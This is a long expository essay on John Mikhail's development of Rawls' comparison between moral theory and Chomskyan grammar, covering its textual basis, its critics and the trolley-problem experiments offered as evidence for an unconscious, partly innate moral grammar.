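# John Mikhail's reconstruction of Rawls' linguistic analogy

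## What Rawls said about grammar and how Mikhail came to it

The linguistic analogy compares moral theory to the study of grammar. John Rawls (1921–2002), an American political philosopher, drew it in Section 9 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), a book defending the principles that people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. The comparison takes up one paragraph and a few later remarks. John Mikhail, a professor of law and philosophy at Georgetown University, has developed it into a research programme. His hypothesis is that people judge right and wrong using a moral grammar, a largely unconscious system of rules and concepts, which researchers can study much as linguists study what a speaker knows of her language.

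Rawls starts from the observation that people who grow up in normal circumstances acquire a sense of justice. They can judge things to be just or unjust, give reasons for their judgments, and usually have some desire to act on them. They can do this for a "potentially infinite number and variety" of cases. Rawls proposes that we think of moral philosophy, at first, as the attempt to describe this capacity. Such a description must provide principles, not just list a person's judgments. If she applied these principles conscientiously and intelligently, together with her beliefs and knowledge of the circumstances, she would reach those same judgments.

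Rawls compares describing our sense of justice to describing a native speaker's sense of grammar. Native speakers can tell well-formed sentences from malformed ones, and linguists try to describe that ability with explicit principles that make the same distinctions. These principles go far beyond the grammar that anyone can recite. Rawls expects the same in ethics. He sees no reason to assume that common-sense precepts will capture our sense of justice, and he thinks a correct account may eventually need "fairly sophisticated mathematics". In a footnote, he cites pages 3 to 9 of *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), by the linguist Noam Chomsky. Rawls (1999) kept all of this when he revised *A Theory of Justice*.

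But Rawls stresses that the proposal is provisional, and within two pages he moves somewhat beyond it. The judgments a theory must fit are considered judgments, the ones we make when our moral capacities are likely to show without distortion. He discards those we make hesitantly, in fear, or with something to gain. A person may revise even some of her considered judgments to fit an attractive account of her sense of justice, and Rawls calls the state in which her principles and considered judgments agree reflective equilibrium. In a modest version, she looks only at accounts that nearly fit what she already thinks, and smooths out a few irregularities. In an ambitious version, she weighs every plausible account together with the arguments for it, and may end up with quite different convictions. The modest version is close to what a linguist does, but Rawls writes that moral philosophy is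 concerned with the ambitious one.

### What Rawls could find in Chomsky

A generative grammar, in Chomsky's sense, is a set of explicit rules that assigns a structure to each sentence of a language. The rules are "generative" in the mathematical sense that they define the sentences of English roughly as an equation defines the points on a curve. They do not describe the steps a speaker goes through as she talks. Linguists want such a grammar because a speaker can understand an unlimited number of new sentences. Her memory is finite, so she cannot have stored them all and must have some finite means of working them out.

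Chomsky holds that speakers know these rules tacitly. In "When he came in, John sat down", "he" can refer to John, but in "He sat down when John came in" it cannot. English speakers agree about this at once, though hardly any could state the rule. Chomsky also has a theory of what all human languages have in common, which he calls Universal Grammar. In the form that made it famous, it is also a theory of the inborn capacities children use to learn language.

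The seven pages that Rawls cites are the opening section of *Aspects*. In them, Chomsky takes as his subject an idealised speaker in a uniform community, and separates her knowledge of the language (competence) from her use of it on a given occasion (performance). He complains that traditional grammars give examples and leave readers to work out the regularities. He also warns that a speaker may be unaware of the rules she has mastered and may describe them wrongly. Rawls' paragraph is recognisably a moral counterpart to this section.

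But Chomsky leaves most of his discussion of children and innate structure for later in the chapter. In the opening section he mentions universal grammar chiefly as an account of the regularities that a grammar of one language can leave out. Rawls cites nothing beyond that section and takes no position on innateness. He comes closest when he remarks that our sense of justice may not derive from "the more obvious learning principles". Mikhail's reading therefore goes beyond what the passage states. In *The Basic Elements of Rawls' Linguistic Analogy*, the third chapter of his book, Mikhail's (2011) main argument is that Rawls was right to model the theory of moral cognition on aspects of Universal Grammar. Rawls uses neither "moral cognition" nor "Universal Grammar" in Section 9.

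### Mikhail's writings and their limits

Mikhail proposed the project in 1995 and completed it as a doctoral dissertation at Cornell in 2000. He organised the dissertation around three questions adapted from Chomsky: what moral knowledge consists in, how people acquire it, and how they use it. In one chapter he interprets Section 9. In another he tries the idea out on trolley problems, stories in which someone can save several people from a runaway trolley by doing something that kills one other person. In three more he replies to R. M. Hare, Thomas Nagel and Ronald Dworkin, who had criticised Rawls' conception of moral theory.

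Mikhail had at least one predecessor in defending the analogy at length, though he thought he had none. Proveot (1990) wrote a dissertation on it, *In Defense of a Linguistic Model for Reflective Equilibrium in Ethics*, in Chomsky's department at MIT. She wanted to know whether the analogy helps to explain how moral claims can be justified, given that critics thought it inconsistent with the objectivity of ethics, whereas Mikhail mainly wanted to know what is in people's minds.

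That interest is much clearer in Mikhail's book, *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011). He kept the interpretation of Rawls and the replies to critics, added Peter Singer to the chapter on Hare, and wrote a new concluding chapter. The largest addition, in the middle of the book, sets out the moral grammar hypothesis and then a formal model of it. The model is a sequence of unconscious steps. Someone who hears a trolley story puts the events in chronological order, works out what caused what, marks the effects as good or bad, and attributes intentions to the agent, presuming that he means well. She then classifies the acts much as a lawyer might, for example by identifying one act as a battery and a death as a side effect. Finally, she applies rules, among them a ban on intentional battery and the principle of double effect. That principle permits an otherwise forbidden act if the agent does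 not directly intend the harm, the good outweighs the harm, and no morally better option is available.

Mark Phelan, a philosopher at Lawrence University, reviewed *Elements of Moral Cognition* and praised its account of Chomsky as clear and accurate, and its sketch of a moral grammar as insightful and honest. But he found the book so dense that he feared many readers would give up on it, wondering whether a remark of Rawls' deserved so much effort. He answered that the defence of Rawls is, as Mikhail himself suggests, a "cover story", and that the book's value lies in what Mikhail works out along the way.

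Phelan's main objection is that people disagree about many trolley cases, whereas linguists can rely on their own sense of a sentence because other speakers nearly always share it. In one case, Ned can divert a train onto a loop of track where it will hit a heavy man, whose body will slow it and so save five others. In another, Oscar can divert a train onto a similar loop where a heavy object will slow it, but a man is standing in front of the object. Of the people who judged Ned's case, 52 per cent thought it impermissible to throw the switch; of those who judged Oscar's, 62 per cent thought it permissible. Mikhail takes the majority answer in each case as the considered judgment, which gives him a forbidden act and a permitted one, as double effect requires. Phelan points out that the two patterns of response are close, and that without an explanation of why individuals differ we cannot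 tell whether the slightly more common answer is the considered one. He notes that Mikhail discusses the variation in other papers. Phelan's objection seems right, and it is a particular problem for the analogy, because a linguist who found speakers split 52 to 48 over a sentence would ordinarily call it an unclear case and look elsewhere for evidence.

Another objection concerns the formal model. Only 10 per cent of respondents thought it permissible for Ian to push a large man off a footbridge in front of a train, while 37 per cent thought it permissible for Victor to drop one off by throwing a switch. On Mikhail's analysis, Ian commits three intentional batteries and Victor two, because touching the man counts as a battery. But this works only if respondents assume Ian knows that touching the man is a battery, which Phelan finds implausible. Mikhail stipulates that his agents know the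 effects of their actions, but he needs to explain how ordinary people decide what an agent knew.

Phelan's last complaint is that the book doesn't discuss at length how people acquire moral knowledge. Mikhail's defence is that one must first know what that knowledge consists of. Phelan replies that in linguistics one can follow the argument for innateness before having a good grammar, and that studies of children might help show what moral knowledge is. Mikhail has since developed both halves of his project further in *Chomsky and Moral Philosophy* (2017), a chapter for *The Cambridge Companion to Chomsky*, and in a later handbook chapter on moral intuitions and moral nativism, the view that the mind's innate structure largely determines the specific properties of our moral faculty.

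Mikhail limits his reading of Rawls to four texts from 1950 to 1975: the Princeton dissertation (1950); "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics" (1951), the article that came out of it; Section 9 of *A Theory of Justice*; and "The Independence of Moral Theory" (1975). He leaves out the later work, in which Rawls looked for the materials of a conception of justice in the public culture of a democracy. He says that his real subject is the research programme more than Rawls. The restriction is reasonable, but a reader cannot learn what *A Theory of Justice* as a whole is for from four texts that Mikhail picked for their bearing on moral psychology.

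### The evidence for Chomsky's influence

Rawls clearly took the comparison from Chomsky, since he cites him, but it is harder to settle how far Chomsky shaped his idea of moral theory. According to the archival biography *Rawls, John, 1921-2002*, Rawls came to Harvard as a visitor in 1959 and then accepted a full professorship at MIT, where Chomsky was already teaching. The two men therefore had the opportunity to talk, but this shows only that influence was possible, and Rawls had left MIT before *Aspects* came out. Mikhail also relies on his own conversations with Rawls. These deserve some weight, but they took place more than twenty years after Rawls' book, and Mikhail has an interpretation to defend.

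"The Independence of Moral Theory" is better evidence for the psychological half of Mikhail's reading. In it, Rawls describes the search for reflective equilibrium as "a kind of psychology", which does not presuppose that there are objective moral truths. But he does not develop the comparison with grammar, and he dropped it after 1971. Samuel Freeman, who edited Rawls' *Collected Papers*, dismisses the analogy altogether. Rawls' later silence about it supports Freeman's view, as does his preference in Section 9 for the ambitious kind of reflective equilibrium.

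The revised edition may seem to further support Freeman. Rawls removed a sentence that predicted a "similarity with linguistics". He had based this prediction on the idea that describing one person's sense of grammar would teach us much about the general structure of language. He also removed a passage on whether a theory might lead us to revise our sense of correct grammar. In several places he replaced "moral philosophy" with "moral theory", and he qualified his claim that a theory of justice is a theory by adding "in its initial stages at least".

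Rawls made these changes earlier than the date on the title page suggests. In the preface to the revised *A Theory of Justice*, he explains that he reworked the English text in February and March 1975 for the German edition. "The Independence of Moral Theory" appeared that same year and treats moral theory as the part of moral philosophy that studies people's moral conceptions, which probably explains the change of wording. The passage on revising our sense of grammar had in any case qualified the analogy as much as it supported it. In it Rawls allowed that we may want to change our moral judgments even when the principles fit them perfectly, and said he did not expect a linguistic theory to change our sense of grammar very much. He also kept the main comparison and the footnote to Chomsky, though he cut sentences all around them. He seems to have lost interest in the analogy without ever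 thinking it mistaken.

Historians of Rawls' thought give Chomsky hardly any role in its development. Gališanka (2019), in *John Rawls*, presents the early Rawls as modelling ethics on scientific method, under the influence of the logical positivists, who held that a statement about the world means something only if experience can test it. "Outline" fits this description well. In it, Rawls specifies a class of competent judges and a class of considered judgments, which serve as observations, and then looks for principles that would reproduce those judgments case by case. He compares ethics to inductive logic. Bourke, in *History and Normativity in Political Theory*, argues that other influences, the philosopher Morton White and the admiration for W. V. Quine that White and Rawls shared, spurred Rawls to see how one might test moral claims as one tests empirical ones. White's *Toward Reunion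 in Philosophy* appeared only in 1956, so the method of "Outline" (1951) cannot have come from it. Bourke also notes that Rawls in 1951 called justification the "principal aim" of ethics, which counts somewhat against reading him as mainly describing a mental capacity.

The dates are a bigger problem for Mikhail than for Bourke. Chomsky published *Syntactic Structures*, the book that made his name, in 1957. Two of Mikhail's four texts are six and seven years older, so Chomsky cannot have influenced them. Rawls had his method before he noticed its likeness to linguistics, and he was open about this. In a footnote to the first edition, he wrote that Section 9 follows the general point of view of "Outline", and that the comparison with linguistics is "of course new".

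The texts of 1950 and 1951, then, show only a resemblance to Chomsky's work. In "Outline" Rawls requires that considered judgments be intuitive, meaning that the judge does not reach them by consciously applying a principle, and he wants explicit principles that would yield the same verdicts. In *Syntactic Structures* Chomsky builds his grammar on the sentences that speakers clearly accept or reject, and uses the finished grammar to decide the doubtful ones. Each man could have reached his method without the other. Chomsky had studied under the philosopher Nelson Goodman, and in an earlier section of *A Theory of Justice* Rawls credits Goodman with the idea that we justify rules of inference by adjusting them and our accepted inferences to one another. A common background in the logic and philosophy of science of the 1940s and 1950s would explain why the two methods look alike, and it agrees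 with the historians' account. The claim that Rawls modelled his theory on Chomsky's therefore has to rest almost entirely on a few pages of Section 9.

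## The distinctions Mikhail takes from Chomsky

Mikhail divides the study of morality into seven problems, and he answers Rawls' critics largely by arguing that they run some of these together.

| Problem | Question |
|---|---|
| Descriptive adequacy | What does a person's moral knowledge consist of? |
| Explanatory adequacy | How does she acquire it? |
| Behavioural adequacy | How does she put it to use? |
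| Neurocognitive adequacy | How does the brain realise it? |
| Evolutionary adequacy | How did it evolve in the human species? |
| Normative adequacy | Which moral principles are justified? |
| Metaethical adequacy | How can anyone justify a moral principle at all? |

The questions from descriptive to evolutionary adequacy are empirical, and linguists ask the same ones about language. The normative and metaethical questions have no counterpart in linguistics, because nobody asks whether English speakers are justified in putting adjectives before nouns. Martin (2012), in *Against the Linguistic Analogy*, a master's thesis that criticises Mikhail's model, explains that "knowledge" here means a system implicit in the mind, not a set of justified true beliefs. In this sense a bigot has moral knowledge, just as someone whose teachers despise her dialect still knows a language.

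Mikhail finds eight elements of Chomsky's framework in Rawls' analogy:

1. an argument that the mind contains a moral grammar, since a finite mind can judge an unlimited number of cases;
2. the problem of descriptive adequacy;
3. the distinction between descriptive and observational adequacy;
4. the distinction between operative and express principles;
5. the distinction between descriptive and explanatory adequacy;
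6. the distinction between competence and performance;
7. the view that one needs a theory to draw the line between competence and performance;
8. the importance of idealization, or deliberately simplifying what one studies.

Rawls uses hardly any of these terms, so Mikhail has to match each element to one of Rawls' remarks. Some of the matches are easy. For example, when Rawls writes that a description of our sense of justice is not "simply a list" of our judgments, he is separating descriptive from observational adequacy without using those terms. Explanatory adequacy has the weakest support in Section 9, a passing remark about learning principles.

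### Competence and performance

"The patient the nurse liked recovered" is plainly English. We get it from "The patient recovered" by a rule that lets us put a clause after a noun to say which person we mean. If we apply the rule again, to "the nurse", we get "The patient the nurse the doctor hired liked recovered", which most people who hear it take for nonsense. It means that the doctor hired the nurse, the nurse liked the patient, and the patient recovered. A linguist could add a special rule against applying the first one twice, but it is simpler to suppose that the sentence is grammatical and that we get lost because we have to hold three nouns in mind before we reach the first verb. Readers can work the sentence out if they have time and can write it down.

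A speaker's competence can cover a sentence even when her performance fails. The ideal speaker-listener of Chomsky (1965) never fails like this. *On Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, an essay in the journal *Inference*, reproduces his list of conditions that do not affect this speaker: limits of memory, distractions, shifts of attention and interest, and mistakes in applying what she knows. These conditions, which Chomsky calls "grammatically irrelevant", change what English speakers say but not the rules of English.

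A moral counterpart would be a judge who owns shares in a chemical company. Some villagers sue the company for poisoning their well, and she finds that it owes them nothing. A year earlier, in a case with the same facts but a company in which she had no shares, she found for the villagers. It is more natural to say that she knows what justice requires and that her interest in the verdict interfered with her judgment than that her sense of justice contains a rule in favour of firms she has invested in. Complexity can have a similar effect. Martin points out that someone may judge a very complicated story differently from a simple one that is morally equivalent.

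Rawls uses his conditions for a considered judgment to keep out errors of this kind. He excludes judgments made in fear or with something to gain, and he presumes that the person has the ability, the opportunity and the desire to reach a correct decision. Someone too tired to follow the facts lacks the ability, someone who must answer in two seconds lacks the opportunity, and the judge with the shares may lack the desire. Rawls says that these criteria are "not arbitrary". Once we regard the sense of justice as a mental capacity, the relevant judgments are those people make in conditions that favour thinking in general, and we can identify those conditions without a moral theory.

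Mikhail adds some features of considered judgments from Rawls' 1950 dissertation. As Martin sets them out, a considered judgment is spontaneous, meaning that the person makes it directly on considering the case. It is also stable over time, shared by a class of people, seldom changed by argument, impartial, felt to be certain, and intuitive in the same sense as in "Outline". Mikhail observes that speakers' judgments about grammar have the same features, and takes this as a reason to think that considered judgments reveal a competence too. The inference is weak by itself. After a run of heads, many people immediately feel sure that tails is due and continue to feel sure, but this hardly shows that they know the laws of probability.

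The parallel with language is least secure where emotion is involved. Rawls leaves out judgments we make when we are upset, and Mikhail likewise treats emotional duress as a source of performance errors. But some philosophers, including Jesse Prinz, think our ability to make moral judgments comes from our emotions. If Prinz is right, someone who feels nothing when considering an act of cruelty may misjudge it. Rawls and Mikhail need not exclude all feeling, but if they treat it as only a source of error, they take a side in that dispute.

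Chomsky's uniform speech community is an idealization too, since no two English speakers talk exactly alike. Rawls similarly assumes that people in reflective equilibrium have roughly the same principles or divide along a few traditional lines, and he thinks that describing one educated person's sense of justice might be a good beginning. For the purposes of his book, only the views of "the reader and the author" count. In a passage that Phelan quotes, Mikhail defends idealization by arguing that anyone who studies a cognitive system must find reasonable ways to reduce its complexity. That is true, but it is safer to ignore the judge's shares than to ignore a disagreement between two calm, disinterested people, who may simply have different moral competences. Rawls writes that if people's conceptions of justice differ, how they differ is "a matter of first importance".

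### Operative and express principles

A woman might say that lying is always wrong, but approve at once when asked about someone who lies to a murderer about where his intended victim is hiding. Her express principle is the ban on lying that she states, and her operative principles are those that produced her verdict. Unless something distorted that verdict, her operative principles do not include a ban on lying without exceptions. Perhaps she thinks that one may lie to save a life, or that a murderer has no right to the truth, but has never put either thought into words. To find out, a researcher has to ask her about more cases, because if asked for her principles again, she will only repeat the ban on lying.

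Mikhail uses this distinction against the two best-known psychologists of moral development. Jean Piaget (1896–1980) questioned Swiss children about lies, broken cups and the rules of marbles. Lawrence Kohlberg (1927–1987) asked people whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug that his dying wife needs and he cannot afford. Kohlberg assigned them to stages of moral development by the reasons they gave, so two people who gave opposite answers could be at the same stage. Mikhail objects that such methods reveal express principles, because they show how well people can explain and defend their judgments. A child who can't say why an accident is less bad than a deliberate injury may still have a rule that separates them, much as a four-year-old uses the past tense without being able to explain it.

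The criticism fits Kohlberg better than Piaget. Piaget studied how children played marbles as well as what they said about the rules, and he thought their conscious grasp of a rule lagged behind their practice. It is also reasonable to study express principles, since giving and accepting reasons is a large part of moral life, but it is a mistake to assume that the reasons people give produced their judgments. Rawls wants principles that would lead us to our judgments "with their supporting reasons", so he does not set aside the reasons people give as completely as Mikhail does.

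### Three levels of adequacy

Suppose the same woman gives four verdicts. She thinks it is permissible to lie to the murderer, or to a friend about a surprise party. She thinks it is wrong for a dealer to lie to a customer about a car's brakes, or for a man to lie to his sister about their father's will.

A theory is observationally adequate if it records these verdicts correctly. A list of the verdicts is enough, and so is an arbitrary rule, such as one that permits lying to murderers and friends but not to customers and sisters.

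A descriptively adequate theory must correctly describe the moral knowledge behind the verdicts. One candidate, a welfare rule, permits a lie whenever it does more good than harm. Another, a rights rule, permits a lie only if the hearer has no right to the truth. Both rules yield all four verdicts, so both are observationally adequate, but at most one is the rule she uses. A new case can help decide between them. A doctor tells a dying patient that he will recover, and the patient spends his last weeks happily. If no harm follows, the welfare rule permits the lie, but the rights rule forbids it. If she condemns the doctor, a researcher has reason to prefer the rights rule, though another rule may fit her judgments even better.

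Martin defines descriptive adequacy a little differently, and also requires a theory to account for more data than its rivals and make correct predictions. Meeting these two requirements is better understood as evidence that a theory describes its object correctly, since two theories could do equally well on both and still describe different minds.

Explanatory adequacy concerns how the woman came to have the rights rule. As a child she presumably heard that lying is wrong, got into trouble for some lies, and noticed adults telling other lies. The welfare rule may fit those lessons equally well. An explanatorily adequate theory would correctly describe her inborn state and show why a child with that state and such experiences arrives at the rights rule. Chomsky likewise wants a theory that picks out the right grammar from those compatible with what a child hears. The definition does not settle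 how much is inborn. The inborn state might include some notion of a right to the truth, or little more than a general ability to learn from examples.

### The objections of Nagel, Brandt and Daniels

Thomas Nagel, an American philosopher, objected to the analogy in a 1973 review of *A Theory of Justice*. He argued that native speakers' intuitions settle what counts as English, but that something ordinary people agree in condemning is not necessarily wrong, so a plausible ethical theory can change our moral intuitions. He thought linguistics has no equivalent, because the final test of a linguistic theory is whether it explains the data. He was rejecting Rawls' suggestion, which Rawls later cut, that a linguistic theory might change our sense of grammar a little.

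Mikhail denies that speakers' intuitions are decisive even in linguistics. Nearly everyone rejects the sentence about the patient, but linguists still count it as English. Theory can also change such intuitions, since the sentence begins to sound possible once someone has explained who hired whom. Mikhail answers Nagel's point about what people agree in condemning by saying that it confuses two problems. People's agreement is evidence about the principles they have, which is a matter of descriptive adequacy, while whether those principles are justified is a matter of normative adequacy.

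Mikhail is right about linguistics, but part of Nagel's contrast still holds. When a linguist overrules speakers about the tangled sentence, she appeals to other things the same speakers know. It makes little sense to suppose that all of them, with no slip of memory or attention, are mistaken about their own language, but a whole society could have been mistaken about slavery even if it judged calmly and had nothing to gain. Mikhail can accept this because he uses the distinction between competence and performance to describe people's moral principles, not to show that those principles are correct.

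Richard Brandt, another American philosopher, objected in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) that Rawls' method may only reshuffle our moral prejudices. Our moral beliefs depend on who brought us up, and making them consistent does not make them more credible. The demand for consistency also gives us no way to decide what to give up when a general principle conflicts with a judgment about a particular case.

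Norman Daniels, a philosopher who did much to develop Rawls' method, made a narrower version of this charge. He defended the ambitious kind of reflective equilibrium, but thought the comparison with linguistics fits only the modest kind, which leaves most of our existing opinions unchanged.

Mikhail replies that Rawls starts from considered judgments, not from whatever people happen to think, and that nobody can say exactly which judgments these are before having a theory. A researcher begins with judgments that look undistorted, looks for principles that would produce them, and uses those principles to reconsider doubtful judgments. Linguists do the same when they call the tangled sentence grammatical because rules that account for clear cases allow it. They then test the theory, and with it the line between competence and performance, against further evidence. This answers the charge that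 Rawls accepts every prejudice as data, but a prejudice may still survive the procedure. For example, someone in a slave-owning society who owned no slaves might have approved of slavery calmly, confidently and without hope of gain.

### Can a theorist explain away every counterexample?

Mikhail's reply risks letting a theorist dismiss as distorted any judgment that conflicts with his theory, in which case no judgment could count against it. Suppose he thinks that people follow the welfare rule about lying, and then finds that most of them condemn the doctor. He can say that pity for the patient confused them.

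He can do so legitimately only if he has independent evidence of the confusion. A linguist who blames memory for our trouble with the tangled sentence can predict that people will do better with pencil and paper, and worse if another clause is embedded. Psychologists can measure memory with strings of digits, without using any theory of grammar. One could test the explanation of the judge's verdict too. If her shares biased her, she should decide differently once she has sold them, and colleagues with no shares should find for the villagers. If she owned shares in a company that was suing, she should favour the plaintiff. Many courts disqualify a judge with a financial stake before she gives a verdict, so they do not need to know that her verdict would be wrong.

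The theorist also has to treat welcome and unwelcome judgments alike. If he throws out hurried answers that contradict his principles, he must also throw out those that agree with them. If people have time, understand the story, have nothing to gain and still condemn the doctor, he should change his theory. Rawls says a person is especially likely to revise a judgment if an explanation undermines her confidence in it and she finds she can accept a new one. Her acceptance is some protection against a theorist who explains away too much, though people sometimes accept a conclusion because they are tired of arguing.

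Mikhail is in a weaker position here than the linguist. According to Martin, Mikhail holds that a theory of moral competence must come before an account of moral performance, so defenders of the analogy don't have to explain performance yet. Martin objects that this commits them to privileging some judgments and rejecting others as errors. To answer him, they need some evidence of how haste, confusion or self-interest affects the judgments they reject, though not a complete account of performance.

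Mikhail's treatment of his own data shows why. Phelan quotes him as calling it a "simplifying assumption" that the majority's answer to a trolley case is the considered judgment. To turn that assumption into a finding about Ned's case, where respondents were almost evenly divided, he would need some sign that the minority were more hurried, confused or self-interested than the majority. Their being outnumbered is not such a sign, because most people also reject the tangled sentence, and linguists still side with the few who can follow it.

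Martin also cites differences between men's and women's moral judgments, and a tendency to favour the young, one's kin and members of one's own group. He argues that Mikhail cannot explain these patterns, so either Mikhail's moral grammar contains the wrong rules or a moral grammar is the wrong model. Mikhail might answer that favouring one's kin is a form of self-interest and therefore a performance error. But a childless bystander with nothing to gain may also think that a father should save his own child before two strangers' children.

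Mikhail would have to appeal to the requirement that a considered judgment be impartial to exclude the bystander's verdict. As Martin reads Rawls' dissertation, this means giving due weight to the interests at stake. We can check whether someone was tired or had a financial stake in the outcome without knowing the right answer, but we cannot say how much weight a father should give his own child's interests without making a moral judgment ourselves. A theorist who discards the bystander's verdict as partial cannot then claim to have discovered that moral competence is impartial.

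## The arguments for unconscious and innate moral principles

Mikhail thinks that Rawls hardly carried out the programme he proposed in Section 9. Rawls wanted "a kind of moral geometry" but admitted that his own reasoning fell far short of it, and Mikhail tries to supply the missing rigour with a formal model. Mikhail also objects that Rawls starts with institutions, looking first for principles to govern a society's constitution and economy and only later asking what individuals owe one another. This order suits a book about social justice, but someone studying moral competence has good reason to start with single acts, much as a linguist starts with single sentences. People judge single acts readily, and a researcher can change one detail at a time.

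Finally, Mikhail complains that Rawls overlooks nativism. In the last part of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls describes how a child acquires a sense of justice. She loves and obeys her parents, then learns her role in various groups, and eventually becomes attached to principles for their own sake. Rawls draws on Piaget and Kohlberg here, and doesn't ask whether any of the principles are innate. He later told Mikhail that he had meant his theory to be consistent with innate moral principles, but not to require them. This fits Section 9, which doesn't mention innateness. The arguments for innateness are therefore Mikhail's own, and Rawls' theory could still be right if they fail.

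### The argument for moral grammar

Mikhail argues first that people have a moral grammar, and then that part of it is innate. The argument for moral grammar goes roughly as follows:

1. People can judge an unlimited number of acts, including acts unlike any they have come across, and they usually do so quickly.
2. A finite mind cannot have stored a verdict on every act, so people must work out their verdicts from a finite set of rules.
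3. A story about an act need not mention intentions, means or side effects, yet people's verdicts depend on them. People must therefore add this structure to the story before they apply a rule.
4. People usually cannot state the rules, so they must know them unconsciously.

As Martin notes, this is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how good the alternatives are. People's ability to judge an unlimited number of cases is weak evidence by itself, because someone could do the same with a single rule, by counting the lives saved and lost, or by consulting her feelings. Mikhail has to show that people's verdicts form a pattern that simpler explanations can't account for, and he uses trolley problems to do so.

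In Bystander, a runaway train is heading for five men. A woman can throw a switch to turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In Footbridge, she is on a bridge over the track and can stop the train only by pushing a large man in front of it. In both cases, acting would kill one man and save five, but most people think it is permissible for her to throw the switch and impermissible to push the man.

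Mikhail explains the difference with a diagram he calls an act tree. He takes the idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who studied how we do one thing by doing another. In Bystander, the woman turns the train by throwing the switch, and saves the five by turning the train. Turning the train also makes it hit the man, but hitting him does not save anyone, so the collision belongs on a side branch of the tree. In Footbridge, she saves the five by making the train hit the man, so the collision lies on the tree's main line, between her first movement and her goal.

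Both collisions are batteries, meaning harmful contact with someone who has not consented to it. The principle of double effect allows the battery in Bystander because it is a side effect, the five lives outweigh the one, and the agent has no better option. In Footbridge, the battery is the means of stopping the train, so the principle does not allow it and the ban on intentional battery forbids the push.

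Because Mikhail's rule covers battery as well as killing, it avoids a long-standing difficulty for double effect. Someone who defended the push might say that the woman does not intend the man's death, since she only needs his body to stop the train and would be delighted if he survived. But even if she does not intend his death, she certainly intends the impact, which is a battery.

### What the experiments found

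Mikhail ran six trolley experiments between 1995 and 1999 with his MIT colleagues Cristina Sorrentino and Elizabeth Spelke. *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar* (Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke 1998) covers three of them, with 125 men and women aged 18 to 60. The participants largely agreed about which acts were permissible, and their verdicts fitted the act trees. But they gave very different reasons for these verdicts and consistently failed to state the principles that Mikhail and colleagues thought they were using. Many seemed puzzled when small changes in the wording altered their intuitions.

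In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (2007), Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, including Mikhail, tested the same idea on about 5,000 visitors to a website. The visitors came from 120 countries, but most were American. In a version of Bystander, 89 per cent thought it permissible for Denise, a passenger, to turn the train. In a version of Footbridge, 11 per cent thought it permissible for Frank to push the man.

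This difference is large, but it need not be due to double effect, because Frank touches the man and exposes him to a new danger, whereas Denise only redirects an existing one. To remove these differences, Hauser and colleagues used the loop cases of Ned and Oscar, which differ only in that Ned needs the man's body to slow the train. Ned's act was judged permissible by 56 per cent of participants, and Oscar's by 72 per cent.

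Mikhail's earlier figures were 48 and 62 per cent, so the gap is about the same size in both studies and in the direction that double effect predicts. It also appeared in every group Hauser and colleagues could test, whether divided by age, sex, religion or education. This is good evidence that the difference between means and side effects influences people's judgments.

The figures fit Mikhail's rule much less well. In the larger study, most people thought Ned's act permissible, and only 44 per cent thought it impermissible. If the majority answer is the considered judgment, as Mikhail assumes, double effect gives the wrong verdict. Double effect implies that Oscar may throw the switch but Ned may not. If the people who judged Ned were like those who judged Oscar, at most 44 per cent can have held both judgments.

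The real proportion is probably lower. Hauser and colleagues wrote again to people who had judged only one of the two cases and had given the answer that double effect predicts. About 20 weeks later, 207 of them judged the other case, and only a third gave the predicted answer to both.

Double effect also fails to explain why people judge Ned more leniently than Victor, who drops a man off a footbridge, and Victor more leniently than Ian, who pushes a man off one. All three use a man's body to stop a train, and a rule that simply forbids intentional battery forbids all three acts, however many batteries each involves. The results suggest either that people give some weight to whether a harm is a means, along with physical contact and other factors, or that only some people follow double effect.

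### Does failing to explain a judgment show that a rule is unconscious?

Hauser and colleagues also asked people who permitted Denise's act and condemned Frank's to explain the difference. They counted an explanation as sufficient if it named any factual difference between the two stories and said that the judgment rested on it. Only 30 per cent of the explanations they analysed met this lenient standard, rising to 41 per cent among people who had read some moral philosophy. Some of the people who fell short said that they had a gut feeling. Others defended Denise by citing the number of lives saved and condemned Frank because killing is wrong, without noticing that Denise kills someone too.

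These percentages leave out 267 of the 597 explanations, which Hauser and colleagues set aside because they were blank or added an assumption to the story, such as that a man's body cannot stop a train. Someone who believed this had an excellent reason to condemn Frank, and could state it. Hauser and colleagues suspect that people invent such assumptions afterwards because they can't account for their verdicts. That may often be true, but to find out, one would have to ask people about their assumptions before they give a verdict.

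Sixty-eight people judged the Ned and Oscar cases differently and explained why. Hauser and colleagues discarded 45 of these explanations and found 3 of the remaining 23 sufficient. So most people who draw the distinction probably cannot state it, but this finding depends on only 20 people.

Being unable to state a rule does not show that someone follows one unconsciously. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt found that people who condemn disgusting acts often cannot say why, and he attributes their verdicts to quick emotional reactions. The cases of Ned and Oscar, who both throw a switch with the same results, help Mikhail respond. If people feel worse about what Ned does, they must at least have noticed that Ned needs the man to be on the track. Mikhail's claim that people analyse an act before they react to it is more plausible than his claim that they then apply the principle of double effect.

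In *Reviving Rawls's linguistic analogy inside and out*, the philosopher Ron Mallon regards the analogy as a valuable guide to research but finds no evidence of a specialised moral faculty. He doubts that we can infer an inner grammar from a pattern of judgments, since a principle may describe the pattern without producing it. Hauser, Young and Cushman unintentionally illustrate this in *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*. They note that a baseball fielder can run to where a ball will land without being able to state the mathematics of its path, and conclude that his brain must be doing the computation. But studies suggest that fielders use a simpler method. They run so that the ball keeps rising at a steady rate in their view, which brings them to the right place without calculating where the ball will land.

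Mallon's objection is more serious for Mikhail than a similar objection would be for Chomsky, because Mikhail's model, unlike a generative grammar, is meant to describe the steps people go through to reach a verdict. Mikhail therefore needs evidence about those steps as well as the verdicts.

### The argument from the poverty of the moral stimulus

Mikhail's argument for innateness starts from the principles that the argument for moral grammar is meant to establish:

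1. Children come to use certain moral principles, such as the ban on intentional battery and the principle of double effect.
2. Nobody teaches them these principles explicitly, and their experience fits many other principles equally well.
3. General methods of learning would not lead children from that experience to these principles.
4. Children's minds must therefore contribute something that is specific to morality.

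Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke give a shorter argument. They say that if people are unaware of their operative principles, they do not teach them explicitly to their children, and they propose that the principles develop from an innate faculty. This omits the claim about general methods of learning, which the argument needs because people can also learn rules that nobody states to them. They learn how close to stand to a stranger this way, for example, and the proper distance varies from country to country.

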